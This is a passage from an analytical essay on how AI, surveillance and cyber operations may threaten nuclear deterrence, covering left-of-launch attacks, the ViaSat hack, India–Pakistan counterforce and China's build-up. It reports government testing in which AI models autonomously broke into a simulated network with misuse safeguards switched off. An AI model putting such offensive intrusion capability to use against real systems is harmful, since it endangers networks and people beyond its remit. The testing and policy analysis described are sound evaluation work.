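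Even if cyberattacks did cause some missile tests to fail, that would be weak evidence that they would work in war. Engineers prepare a test for weeks, often at a known site, and fit the missile with instruments that report on its flight. An attacker has far fewer opportunities to interfere with a missile that its crew has kept in a tunnel and drives out to a highway to launch.

The Pentagon calls stopping a missile before it takes off "left of launch". The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy looked for a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. It has since come to cover air and missile strikes as well as cyber attacks and sabotage. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this turns missile defence into a first-strike capability. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned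 American missile shield, has said left-of-launch attacks will be a core part of it.

Such an attack also requires a correct forecast that a launch is coming. Rhombus, an American company that sells AI forecasts to the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. Most of these predictions presumably concerned less important events than a nuclear launch. Still, a government that relied on forecasts with a 22% error rate could attack nuclear forces that had no orders to fire.

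### The ViaSat attack

Russia's attack on a satellite internet network in 2022 is much better documented. On 24 February, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, the attack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but it did not damage the satellite. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, later shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the armed forces had used the satellite service mainly as a backup to landlines. The attack was well timed and presumably affected the modems as its planners intended, but Ukraine's government and army went on giving orders. Within days they were receiving terminals for Starlink, another satellite network.

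Nuclear forces also usually have several ways to receive an order. Fetter and Sankaran think replacing a few big communication and warning satellites with large constellations of small ones could make nuclear command more resilient. The ViaSat attack suggests a limit to this, because hundreds of satellites may still depend on the same ground equipment or software. Ukraine could also wait a few days for new terminals, while a nuclear force under a disarming strike might have less than half an hour.

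### What AI had changed by December 2026

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, although AISI had not planted a way in. The first model to beat one of AISI's simulated company networks did so that April, against a small, weakly defended network.

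In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated software protected the computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One standard protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

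The test doesn't show that AI can get into a nuclear system. The models started with a connection to the target network, and getting that connection may be the hardest part if the owner keeps its nuclear network apart from the internet. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users or old equipment. In one respect it may resemble a nuclear network more than most company networks do, because all its computers were on the fictional company's own premises.

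Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret. The statement doesn't concern nuclear systems or show that anyone can read or forge a nuclear order.

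Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive communications, had urged the operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). American officials didn't say that anyone had broken current encryption (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If an adversary decrypted years of old messages, it would learn where launchers used to be, which is of little use by itself. It might also learn how crews behave when they prepare to leave their base, and those habits change more slowly.

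The two companies told the American government about the weaknesses first. Other nuclear-armed states now have reason to think that Washington knows of flaws in widely used codes, but they can't tell from the statement which codes. A state that protects its nuclear orders with secret keys shared in advance may not be affected, but its leaders would have trouble being sure of that.

### Access that nobody can prove

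Lindsay and Gartzke explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a state usually advertises its nuclear weapons to deter others, but has to keep its access to an opponent's network secret because the opponent would otherwise cut it off. An attacker therefore can't use that access to make the opponent back down, because proving that the access is real would help the opponent remove it.

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* adds a hidden ability to stop a launch to a standard model of a crisis. Two states can each stand firm or give way. Each prefers winning (w) to a compromise in which both give way (c), a compromise to giving way alone (s), and anything to the disaster that follows if both stand firm (d). In the basic game, without cyber attacks, there is an equilibrium in which each side stands firm with probability

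(w − c) / (w − c + s − d)

using the other side's values. If both sides value these outcomes at 1, 0, −1 and −20, each stands firm 5% of the time, and disaster follows in 0.25% of crises.

Suppose one side secretly gains access that it expects to stop the opponent's launch 95% of the time, and that stopping the launch counts as winning. That side now does better by standing firm, whatever the opponent does. The opponent would give way if it knew and believed this, but because it doesn't know, it still stands firm 5% of the time. Both sides therefore stand firm in 5% of crises, 20 times as often as before. If the access works as well as expected, disaster still follows in only 0.25% of crises, but if it works only half the time, disaster follows in 2.5%.

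The defender can't prove that nobody has access to its network. If its leaders think there is a 20% chance of an intruder, and an inspection would detect one that is present half the time, a clean inspection lowers the chance only to about 11%. Further inspections help if each has an independent chance of finding the intruder, but not if they all miss it for the same reason.

AI could improve a state's inspections of its own command network. The state could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra against a copy of the network and fix the vulnerabilities it found. But North Korea would be unlikely to show its command network to an American company's model, and a weaker model that it could run itself might miss vulnerabilities that a stronger one would find.

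Lindsay notes in *Digital Strangelove* that strict classification also makes it harder for the attacker's own officials to coordinate cyber options with nuclear war plans. He accepts that a government may reasonably want such options to limit damage if deterrence fails, but thinks its leaders should deliberately weigh them against the risk of causing deterrence to fail.

### Spying that looks like an attack

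Governments have reason to enter an opponent's nuclear networks for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. A defender that finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, since someone who can read a system may also be close to disabling it. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) lists spying mistaken for an attack among the new ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. He also argues that fear of cyber operations could pressure a state into using its weapons before it lost them, regardless of how well those operations would work.

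The danger is greater when the same system serves nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's communications and sensors to gain an advantage in the fighting. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) points out that some of these also serve nuclear forces, so attacking them would weaken nuclear command even if nobody intended that. For example, the infrared satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles, as they did when Iraq and Iran fired them. An enemy could want to blind the satellites to hide either kind of attack.

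The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that the American military expects and plans to attack enemy communications, but that its plans don't account for the escalation that could follow. Cyber weapons may also spread beyond their intended target. The ViaSat attack cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which had nothing to do with the war. If malware meant for an air-defence network reached a nuclear one in the same way, the victim might not believe it was an accident and could not easily rule out that a third country was responsible. Some proposals call for the United States and China to handle such incidents together, but many small arsenals belong to states outside any such arrangement.

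### How far an attacker could rely on its access

Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* gives the main reply to these fears. He takes the risks seriously, but thinks the practical difficulties of gaining remote access to a nuclear command system and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". Ordinary maintenance can also end an intruder's access, even if no one discovers the intrusion. An intruder with a 10% chance each month of losing access through an update or new equipment would have only a 28% chance of keeping it for a year. In a crisis, when the attacker most needed access, the defender might change its codes, disconnect networks or send orders by messenger.

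A disarming strike would also have to block every route by which a launch order could travel. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. At that rate, an attacker targeting five independent links would disable all of them only about 29% of the time. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery, and couldn't tell from silence after the attack whether a crew had lost contact or was waiting to fire.

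This is a good argument against relying on cyber operations for a disarming strike, but leaders might rely on them anyway. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a study based on wargames, found that the greater danger was overconfidence in cyber access, which encouraged more aggressive counterforce campaigns. A secondary danger was that players whose own command systems were vulnerable had more reason to delegate or automate launch authority. Players don't face real nuclear war and may take risks that a president wouldn't. But the finding about overconfidence fits the crisis model above, in which the extra disasters come from access that works less well than its owner believes.

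The risk of losing access can encourage an attacker to act early. Lindsay and Gartzke write that cyber operations are better used than threatened, while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. An attacker that expects the defender to replace the affected equipment next week has to decide before then whether to use its access, even if the crisis might end peacefully in the meantime.

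## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each have fewer than 200 nuclear warheads, and neither has satellites or missile forces on the American scale. They share a long border and exchanged missile strikes in May 2025. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang argue that India is developing ways to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If they are right, small arsenals may be at risk from regional rivals as well as superpowers.

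India has the stronger conventional forces and wants to be able to punish Pakistan for attacks by militants it believes Pakistan supports. Pakistan threatens to use short-range nuclear weapons against any Indian troops that invade. India's official answer is massive retaliation, but many analysts doubt that an Indian leader would destroy Pakistani cities because of an attack on soldiers. A limited nuclear reply would leave Pakistan able to hit Indian cities with its longer-range missiles. Clary and Narang think some Indian officials therefore want a third option: destroying those missiles.

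### What Indian officials have said and bought

Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that there was a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain an enemy was about to launch. He added that Pakistani use of short-range nuclear weapons would free India to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". The same year, the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, publicly asked why he should bind himself to no first use. In 2019 B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once commanded India's nuclear forces, argued that India could adopt first use against an unstable adversary. He said this would require finding, tracking and destroying nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather.

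Clary and Narang also point to India's weapons. India has developed missiles more accurate than it needs to hit cities, worked on missiles that carry several warheads, and bought Russian S-400 air and missile defences. Former officers told Narang that India could ready some of its nuclear weapons within minutes, which would give Pakistan little warning of an attack.

*India and Counterforce* (Rajagopalan 2020) disputes nearly all of this. Menon's book defends no first use, and he said in an interview that he had not heard a credible scenario in which India needed to strike first. Parrikar was giving a personal opinion. Rajagopalan argues that when retired officers recommend a new doctrine, they confirm that the government still has the old one. He thinks engineers' ambitions explain much of the work on accuracy, and that India bought many of its sensors to watch militants. For example, India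 brought forward the launch of one radar satellite after the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai.

His strongest objection is that India has too few weapons. Using two missiles per target and keeping 20 for China, he calculated that India would need 110 to 174 longer-range missiles, depending on which estimate of Pakistan's force he used. India then had about 60 nuclear missiles of all ranges.

Rajagopalan makes a good case that India hasn't adopted a first-strike policy, but a weaker one that Pakistan can ignore the danger. A satellite bought to watch militants can also photograph a missile garrison. His missile count leaves out conventional missiles, which India used against Pakistani air bases in 2025.

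### Finding Pakistan's launchers

Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers and 36 nuclear-capable aircraft.

| Range of missile | Launchers | Main use against India |
|---|---|---|
| 70 km | 24 | Invading troops, cities close to the border |
| 200 to 450 km | 38 | Military targets and cities in the border region |
| 750 to 2,000 km | 64 | Cities and bases across much of India |

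Pakistan covers about 800,000 square kilometres, nearly seven times the area of North Korea but about a twelfth that of China. Rajagopalan puts the normal flight time of a missile between India and Pakistan at about ten minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel less than 7 kilometres in that time, so an attacker would have to cover about a ninth of the area it would after a 30-minute flight.

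In 2003, India's best satellites could resolve details of about 6 metres, too coarse to find a vehicle. By 2018 India had at least six that could resolve a metre or less, plus two radar satellites. Cartosat-3, which resolves about 30 centimetres, followed in 2019. In October 2024 the government approved a constellation of 52 surveillance satellites, to be in orbit by 2029, with private companies building 31 of them. The programme has had setbacks, including a rocket failure that destroyed a new radar satellite in May 2025.

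The new constellation's 52 satellites would image a target about 15 times a day, or once every 1.6 hours on average, if they passed overhead as often as Planet's sharpest satellites do. A launcher could drive more than 60 kilometres between passes. The constellation should therefore be good at showing when launchers leave a garrison, but it couldn't follow them.

India can also buy commercial images. Planet's larger fleet was already taking daily pictures with a resolution of 3 metres in 2018, and Clary and Narang note that even these can show whether support vehicles are present at a missile base. Outside researchers use such images too, and a passage from their work quoted by EurAsian Times (2026) describes what appear to be newer launchers at Pakistani army garrisons.

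There is little public evidence that India uses AI to search for Pakistani nuclear weapons, and Clary and Narang don't mention AI in their account of Indian surveillance. India has probably treated Pakistani launch sites and hiding places as a top intelligence priority for decades, so software looking for changes there should have more to compare than American analysts had in Iraq in 1991.

India would depend mainly on drones to follow a launcher on the road. Its Israeli-made Herons can reach almost all of Pakistan, and one with a GMTI radar could circle near a storage site and track any launcher that left. But Pakistan's fighters and some of its air-defence missiles can shoot Herons down. India would have to weaken those defences first, as Israel did in Iran, and Pakistan could use the delay to move its launchers.

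Suppose India nevertheless destroyed 90% of the 64 longer-range launchers. About six would survive on average, and missile defences would have to stop their missiles, as Clary and Narang explain using a similar example with five surviving missiles. If the defences had an 80% chance of stopping each of five missiles, they would stop all five only about a third of the time. DRDO, India's military research agency, has claimed a success rate of 99.8% for its own system, which Clary and Narang find hard to believe. Even that success rate wouldn't protect cities the system doesn't cover. Rajagopalan expects it to cover Delhi and perhaps one or two other places, while India has about 60 cities with more than a million people.

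### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites that it said militants used. Both sides then attacked with drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. *Four Days in May* (Clary, Stimson Center, 2025), written later that month, compares the two governments' claims with the public evidence.

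| Claim | Evidence by late May 2025 |
|---|---|
| India hit Pakistani air bases on 10 May | Commercial satellite images confirm most of the strikes |
| India hit three radar sites | Images released by India, but no commercial images |
| Pakistan did major damage to Indian air bases | No images of meaningful damage; India admitted limited damage at four places |
| Pakistan shot down six Indian jets | Evidence for up to four |
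| India hit a nuclear storage site | Almost none, and the Indian Air Force denies it |

The conflict showed that India could hit fixed targets precisely across much of Pakistan. It provided much less evidence about whether India could find hidden launchers, because air bases don't move. Even at the bases, India hit several large hangars, but there is no clear evidence that it destroyed any aircraft inside. At one base, images taken the next day showed runway repairs under way.

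The most sensitive target was Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad. According to BusinessWorld, it is just over a mile from the military body that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary finds no sign that India was aiming at that body. But according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported in Scroll.in's *India focusing on long-range nuclear weapons capable of hitting China*, India attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". India may have chosen them for their conventional role, but Pakistani commanders couldn't be sure during the attack. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared further strikes on its command system.

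About 45 minutes before the attack on Nur Khan, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India. No evidence supports this claim. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to fire its own missiles, or may have misread signs of the coming attack. A misreading would be far more dangerous if Pakistan thought its nuclear launchers were the target.

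The two governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. SIPRI judged that both took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, the Tribune reports. But on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, American officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", and Vice President Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister. The officials haven't said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary thinks it could have concerned preparations to fire conventional ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

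The yearbook also calls this the first known conflict between the two countries to include cyber operations, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The use of cyber operations gives each side another reason to worry about its command system.

BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier work that credits "mutual confidence" for the peaceful end of past crises, meaning that each side trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war. If Pakistan came to believe that India could find most of its launchers, it would have a harder time keeping that confidence, whatever India intended.

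### How Pakistan might protect its force

Pakistan could disperse its weapons earlier. In 2025 it had 15 days between the attack in Kashmir and the first Indian strikes, which is ample time to move launchers out of their garrisons. It could also spread out its aircraft, which normally fly from a handful of bases. Clary and Narang count at least 35 runways long enough for them and another 43 that some could probably use. To be confident of destroying the scattered aircraft, India might need nearly 100 warheads, more than half its present stockpile once it had set some aside for China.

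Pakistan would first have to bring its warheads out of storage, which would be dangerous. If it did this after every serious terrorist attack, nuclear weapons would be on the road in crises that might otherwise stay conventional. Militants in Pakistan have already attacked military facilities, and Clary and Narang warn that moving the weapons frequently would increase the risk of theft. A heavy escort would reduce that risk but make the convoy easier for India to find.

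If Pakistan built more short-range nuclear weapons, India would have more launchers to find and an Indian invasion would be riskier. Pakistan's Nasr missile flies only 60 to 70 kilometres, so its crews would have to deploy close to the fighting, where Indian troops could overrun them. Their commanders would need permission to fire early, or the weapons might be useless. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that critics say such weapons may lower the threshold for nuclear use. Short-range missiles also use warheads that Pakistan could otherwise put on missiles able to reach more Indian cities.

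Pakistan could also loosen control by letting commanders fire if they lost contact with the national leadership. Nagal has recommended attacking an enemy's command system so that the enemy can't order further nuclear strikes, which gives Pakistan a reason to delegate. But if Pakistan did so, an ordinary communications failure could set off a nuclear strike, as with North Korea's plan for automatic retaliation. Rajagopalan points out that attacking the command system might not benefit India, because Pakistan's leaders could lose control of the weapons that survived.

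Other responses have similar drawbacks. Pakistan tested the Ababeel missile in 2017 and said it could carry several warheads to defeat Indian defences, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Pakistan hasn't tested that capability. Putting several warheads on one missile would also let India destroy them all with a single hit. Pakistan is developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, but its range is only 450 kilometres, so the submarines would have to leave home waters to threaten a major Indian city. This would give India an incentive to attack them in port early in a war.

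So far Pakistan has added warheads more slowly than many expected. Clary and Narang cited estimates that it might have as many as 250 by 2025. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 170 in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, and thought it could reach around 200 by the late 2020s. This slower growth is evidence against a rapid arms race. Pakistan could still be worried about the survival of its force, though, because extra launchers, tunnels and decoys may protect it more cheaply than more warheads would.

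### India's exposure to China

China has 620 warheads to India's 190, so India also has to worry about its own launchers. India has 32 launchers for land-based missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres, which Kristensen and Korda estimate carry 48 warheads. Eight Agni-V launchers account for half of those warheads. If China had a 90% chance of destroying each of the eight, it would have about a 43% chance of destroying them all. India's missile submarines are still too few, and most of their missiles too short-ranged, to make up for such a loss.

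Public evidence on how well China can track Indian launchers is scarce. In July 2025 India's deputy army chief said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian military positions during the May fighting, but he didn't explain how India knew. Tracking nuclear launchers would be harder than watching the large conventional forces in that conflict.

China's larger arsenal also limits what India could do to Pakistan. Firing two warheads at each of Pakistan's 64 longer-range launchers would use 128 of India's 190 warheads and leave 62 to deter China, even if every launcher stayed where India had found it. Clary and Narang think India still plans only to retaliate against China, partly because China's larger and increasingly mobile force would be very hard to destroy.

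India's efforts to protect itself from China can still alarm Pakistan. Keeping warheads on missiles lets India disperse them faster if China threatens an attack, but it also lets India use them faster against Pakistan. India has tested the Agni-III, which has a range of more than 3,200 kilometres, on a steep trajectory that brought it down after 1,500 kilometres. That is far enough to reach almost any target in Pakistan.

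## How China reads American AI, and what it has done about it

The New York Times reported on 23 November 2026 that Chinese military researchers fear AI will help American forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. The Chinese researchers warn that AI could speed up detection, tracking and the strike itself, according to a summary of his report, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

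The review is good evidence that the fear exists, but weaker evidence of how widespread it is, because researchers who think American AI is harmless to Chinese missiles have little reason to write papers about it. Two specialists whom Buckley consulted supported the general picture. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, thinks Beijing expects AI to make its missiles much less likely to survive, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote that the risks weigh heavily there.

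Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make a nuclear decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In Li's example, a missile from a submarine takes 14 minutes to arrive. A launcher already on the road would therefore have 29 to 44 minutes to drive away at the traditional pace, but only 15.5 minutes with a 90-second decision. The area it could reach would be 3.5 to eight times smaller, and the attacker would need correspondingly fewer warheads.

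However, a president planning a surprise attack could decide days ahead and leave only the final target positions to the last minute. The traditional figure is closer to the time a president has to respond to an incoming attack. A faster response wouldn't help anyone find a launcher, and AI doesn't shorten the missile's flight.

The claim may matter more for its effect on Chinese planning. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give crews time to put warheads on their missiles. A Chinese officer who believed the 90-second figure would be less willing to rely on having that time.

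### Military journals and official policy

Chinese military journals are an uncertain guide to what China's leaders think. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a study for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cites two reasons for caution. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on decisions under Xi Jinping. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that military texts don't necessarily reflect the leadership's views. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so published articles are probably at least tolerable to the leadership.

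Outsiders have misread Chinese texts before. In 2013 a Chinese defence white paper left out the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some American analysts wondered whether China was dropping it. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that the paper simply had a different format from earlier ones. White papers in 2019 and 2025 repeated the promise.

The November 2025 white paper is the best official evidence of what China wants to improve. It lists early warning, command and control, rapid response, survivability and "missile penetration", or getting through missile defences. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the white paper also accuses the United States of deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense". This fits a fear of AI, but it fits a fear of interceptors and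 accurate conventional missiles equally well. China had worried about both for decades, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021).

### Wu's argument that uncertainty deters

For most of its nuclear history, China had no assurance that any of its weapons would survive an American or Soviet attack. Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, tried to explain why China's leaders nevertheless thought they had a deterrent. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) centers on "first strike uncertainty", the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. If every surviving launcher can retaliate, that probability is 1 − k^n, in the notation used earlier for destroying n launchers.

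Wu quotes a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary. Healey thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. By those figures, a force of 20 launchers would still deter an attacker with a 99.7% chance of destroying each launcher, but it would reassure its owner only if that chance were no higher than 86%. Better surveillance could therefore frighten China long before it gave an American president any real confidence in a disarming strike.

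Wu doesn't think the slightest doubt is enough to deter a first strike. He criticises Lieber and Press for assuming perfect American intelligence in their earlier work on China, but also criticises the political scientist Avery Goldstein for being too optimistic about uncertainty. To find the threshold, Wu looked at when Chinese and foreign leaders began to believe that China could retaliate. He argues that foreign governments believed it once China had missiles that could reach them and were partly protected by mobility and concealment. Chinese leaders also wanted to know that their own crews could launch the missiles independently, which took many years longer.

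A foreign government usually has to assume that a deployed missile works, while the owner knows its defects. Wu thinks this is good for stability, since each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and holds back. Better intelligence could remove that benefit. In early 2024 the press reported an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that didn't open properly. Satellite images then showed covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs.

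China's mobile missiles had weaknesses that AI might exploit. According to Wu, the force normally kept its launchers in garrisons or underground and sent them out only in a crisis or for training. The launch unit for one older missile, the DF-21, had six vehicles, and crews could fire only from sites they had surveyed beforehand. A convoy of six is easier to recognise than a single truck, and it would produce more of the weak signs that Bracken's method combines.

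In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that in each case Chinese retaliation was far from assured. He concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence must be very low. ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reports a former colonel's more confident view that changes over 20 years had given China the ability to retaliate, despite American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive and reach the United States.

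CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. It found that none of the silo missiles would survive an American nuclear strike in 2025, and no more than two or three in 2035. Few mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime. If China had already sent its launchers to underground sites in a crisis, up to 22 launchers would survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

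These results depend on the chances of detection that Wu assumed in 2020, so they don't show that American sensors could find the launchers. The tracking calculations described earlier give reasons to doubt it. Kristensen and colleagues go further and think that no enemy could prevent all retaliation from launchers in tunnels across China's mountains. Even 30 warheads would be a substantial threat, because the 44 American interceptors could engage only 11 of them if each warhead took four interceptors.

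The United States would also run short of warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to keep half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia, which would leave 885 warheads. Aiming two at each of the 320 new silos would use 640. The remaining 245 would be enough for 15 moving launchers if each required 16 warheads, the upper end of Li's estimate. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 104 launchers for the DF-31A and DF-31AG, China's most numerous road-mobile missiles with intercontinental range.

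### An old strategy and a new adversary

China accepted so little assurance for so long that its recent build-up needs an explanation. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Chinese leaders have always sized the force against the country they considered the main threat, and that they still apply this standard but to a changed adversary.

In 1965 China approved a plan for four types of missile, with targets ranging from American bases in Japan to Moscow and the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969 the Soviet Union became the main enemy, and China redirected the programme. By the 1980s Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they then stopped enlarging the force and producing material for warheads. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but this mattered little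 while the two countries were close to being allies.

Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. Zhang writes that China settled the size of its new nuclear force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Its main concern was American counterforce weapons and missile defences. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has 620 now.

The Pentagon started Project Maven only in 2017, and China's recent studies of AI came later. If Zhang's dates are right, fear of AI-assisted surveillance can't have set the size of the build-up, though it may give China a reason to continue it.

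The account explains persuasively why the old force stopped looking adequate, but it explains less well why China built so much so quickly. Building 320 silos was only one of several ways to make retaliation against the United States more reliable.

### What China has built

The table lists the main responses and the threats they address.

| Response | Dates and numbers | Mainly answers | Does little about |
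|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | About 290 in 2019, 620 in 2026 | Missile defence and losses in a first strike | Surveillance |
| New silos | 320 for solid-fuel missiles, begun in 2020, and 30 for liquid-fuel missiles | Precision weapons, by adding targets | Surveillance |
| Submarines | Six now, eight expected by 2030 | Satellites and strikes on land bases | Missile defence and sonar |
| Early warning and launch on warning | Three to five warning satellites | Precision weapons | Missile defence |
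| Military AI | Purchases sought since at least 2023 | Missile defence and the needs of conventional war | Weapons already exposed |

The silos are the largest item and the hardest to explain as an answer to surveillance, because their locations are public. The Federation of American Scientists and other private groups revealed the three fields in 2021, and anyone can now buy pictures of them. But the silos are about 3 kilometres apart, so an attacker has to aim at each one, and they are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images from several companies.

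Submarines can evade surveillance from space. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile that landed more than 7,200 kilometres away in the Pacific, apparently the first full-range test of the JL-2. From waters near China the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States, and the Pentagon believes China has already replaced it on patrol with the longer-range JL-3. CSIS considers China's submarines far noisier than American and Russian ones, and calculates that even the JL-3 couldn't reach most of the United States from protected home waters. More submarines will help China keep some at sea but won't make any of them quieter. National Defense University gives an expected total of eight by 2030.

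Launch on warning would make the silos much more useful, even though the United States knows where they are. The Pentagon counted about five Chinese warning satellites in early 2025, while Cheng and CSIS count three. China also has large ground radars. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting what its military calls an "early warning counterstrike", and cites two American researchers who judge that China has met or nearly met the technical requirements.

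In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his crews to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Chinese account didn't specify whether the battalion had nuclear missiles. They think the new silos and satellites could also support a policy of dispersing and launching quickly in a crisis, but not on warning alone.

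The policy also conflicts with China's practice of keeping nearly all its warheads in storage. China has deployed about 34, more than the 24 that SIPRI estimated in 2024 but far fewer than the new silos would need. Xi has removed many senior officers from the missile force, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would give the force warheads in normal times. Cheng expects Xi to keep the launch decision for himself. This would reduce the danger of a commander firing without orders, but Xi alone would have to judge within a few minutes whether a warning was real.

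Cheng points out that a Chinese warning system might mistake an American conventional missile strike for a nuclear one. Even if the system identified the strike correctly, China might still respond with nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that it could do so if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

### China's own military AI

China is also testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences, according to Stanciuc. That would help a retaliatory strike reach its targets, but it wouldn't help a launcher survive long enough to fire.

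Much of the other work appears to concern conventional war. In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) describe a rapid effort to integrate AI into China's military modernisation. Their research centre at Georgetown University has examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These show what the military wanted to buy, which may be quite different from what it now has.

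China has some of the same data problems as the United States. Its military lacks many of the classified images and radar recordings it would need to train models, The Decoder reports, and it has little combat experience. To help make up for their weaker models, Chinese researchers have used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic systems to train Chinese ones for defence work, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Copying a model's answers can transfer general skill, but it can't supply pictures of American missile submarines or recordings of their machinery.

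The Chinese military's newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the military may no longer be able to keep that promise. A launch-on-warning policy would test it, because Xi would have only a few minutes to decide. Software that sorted warning data quickly would leave him more of that time, but would also make him more dependent on its output.

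### Vulnerability, parity or politics

The vulnerability of China's nuclear force explains the timing of the build-up and most of what it includes. Five years before work on the silos began, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) wrote in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American advances might push China to expand its force, or even to adopt launch on warning. China has since expanded its force and appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

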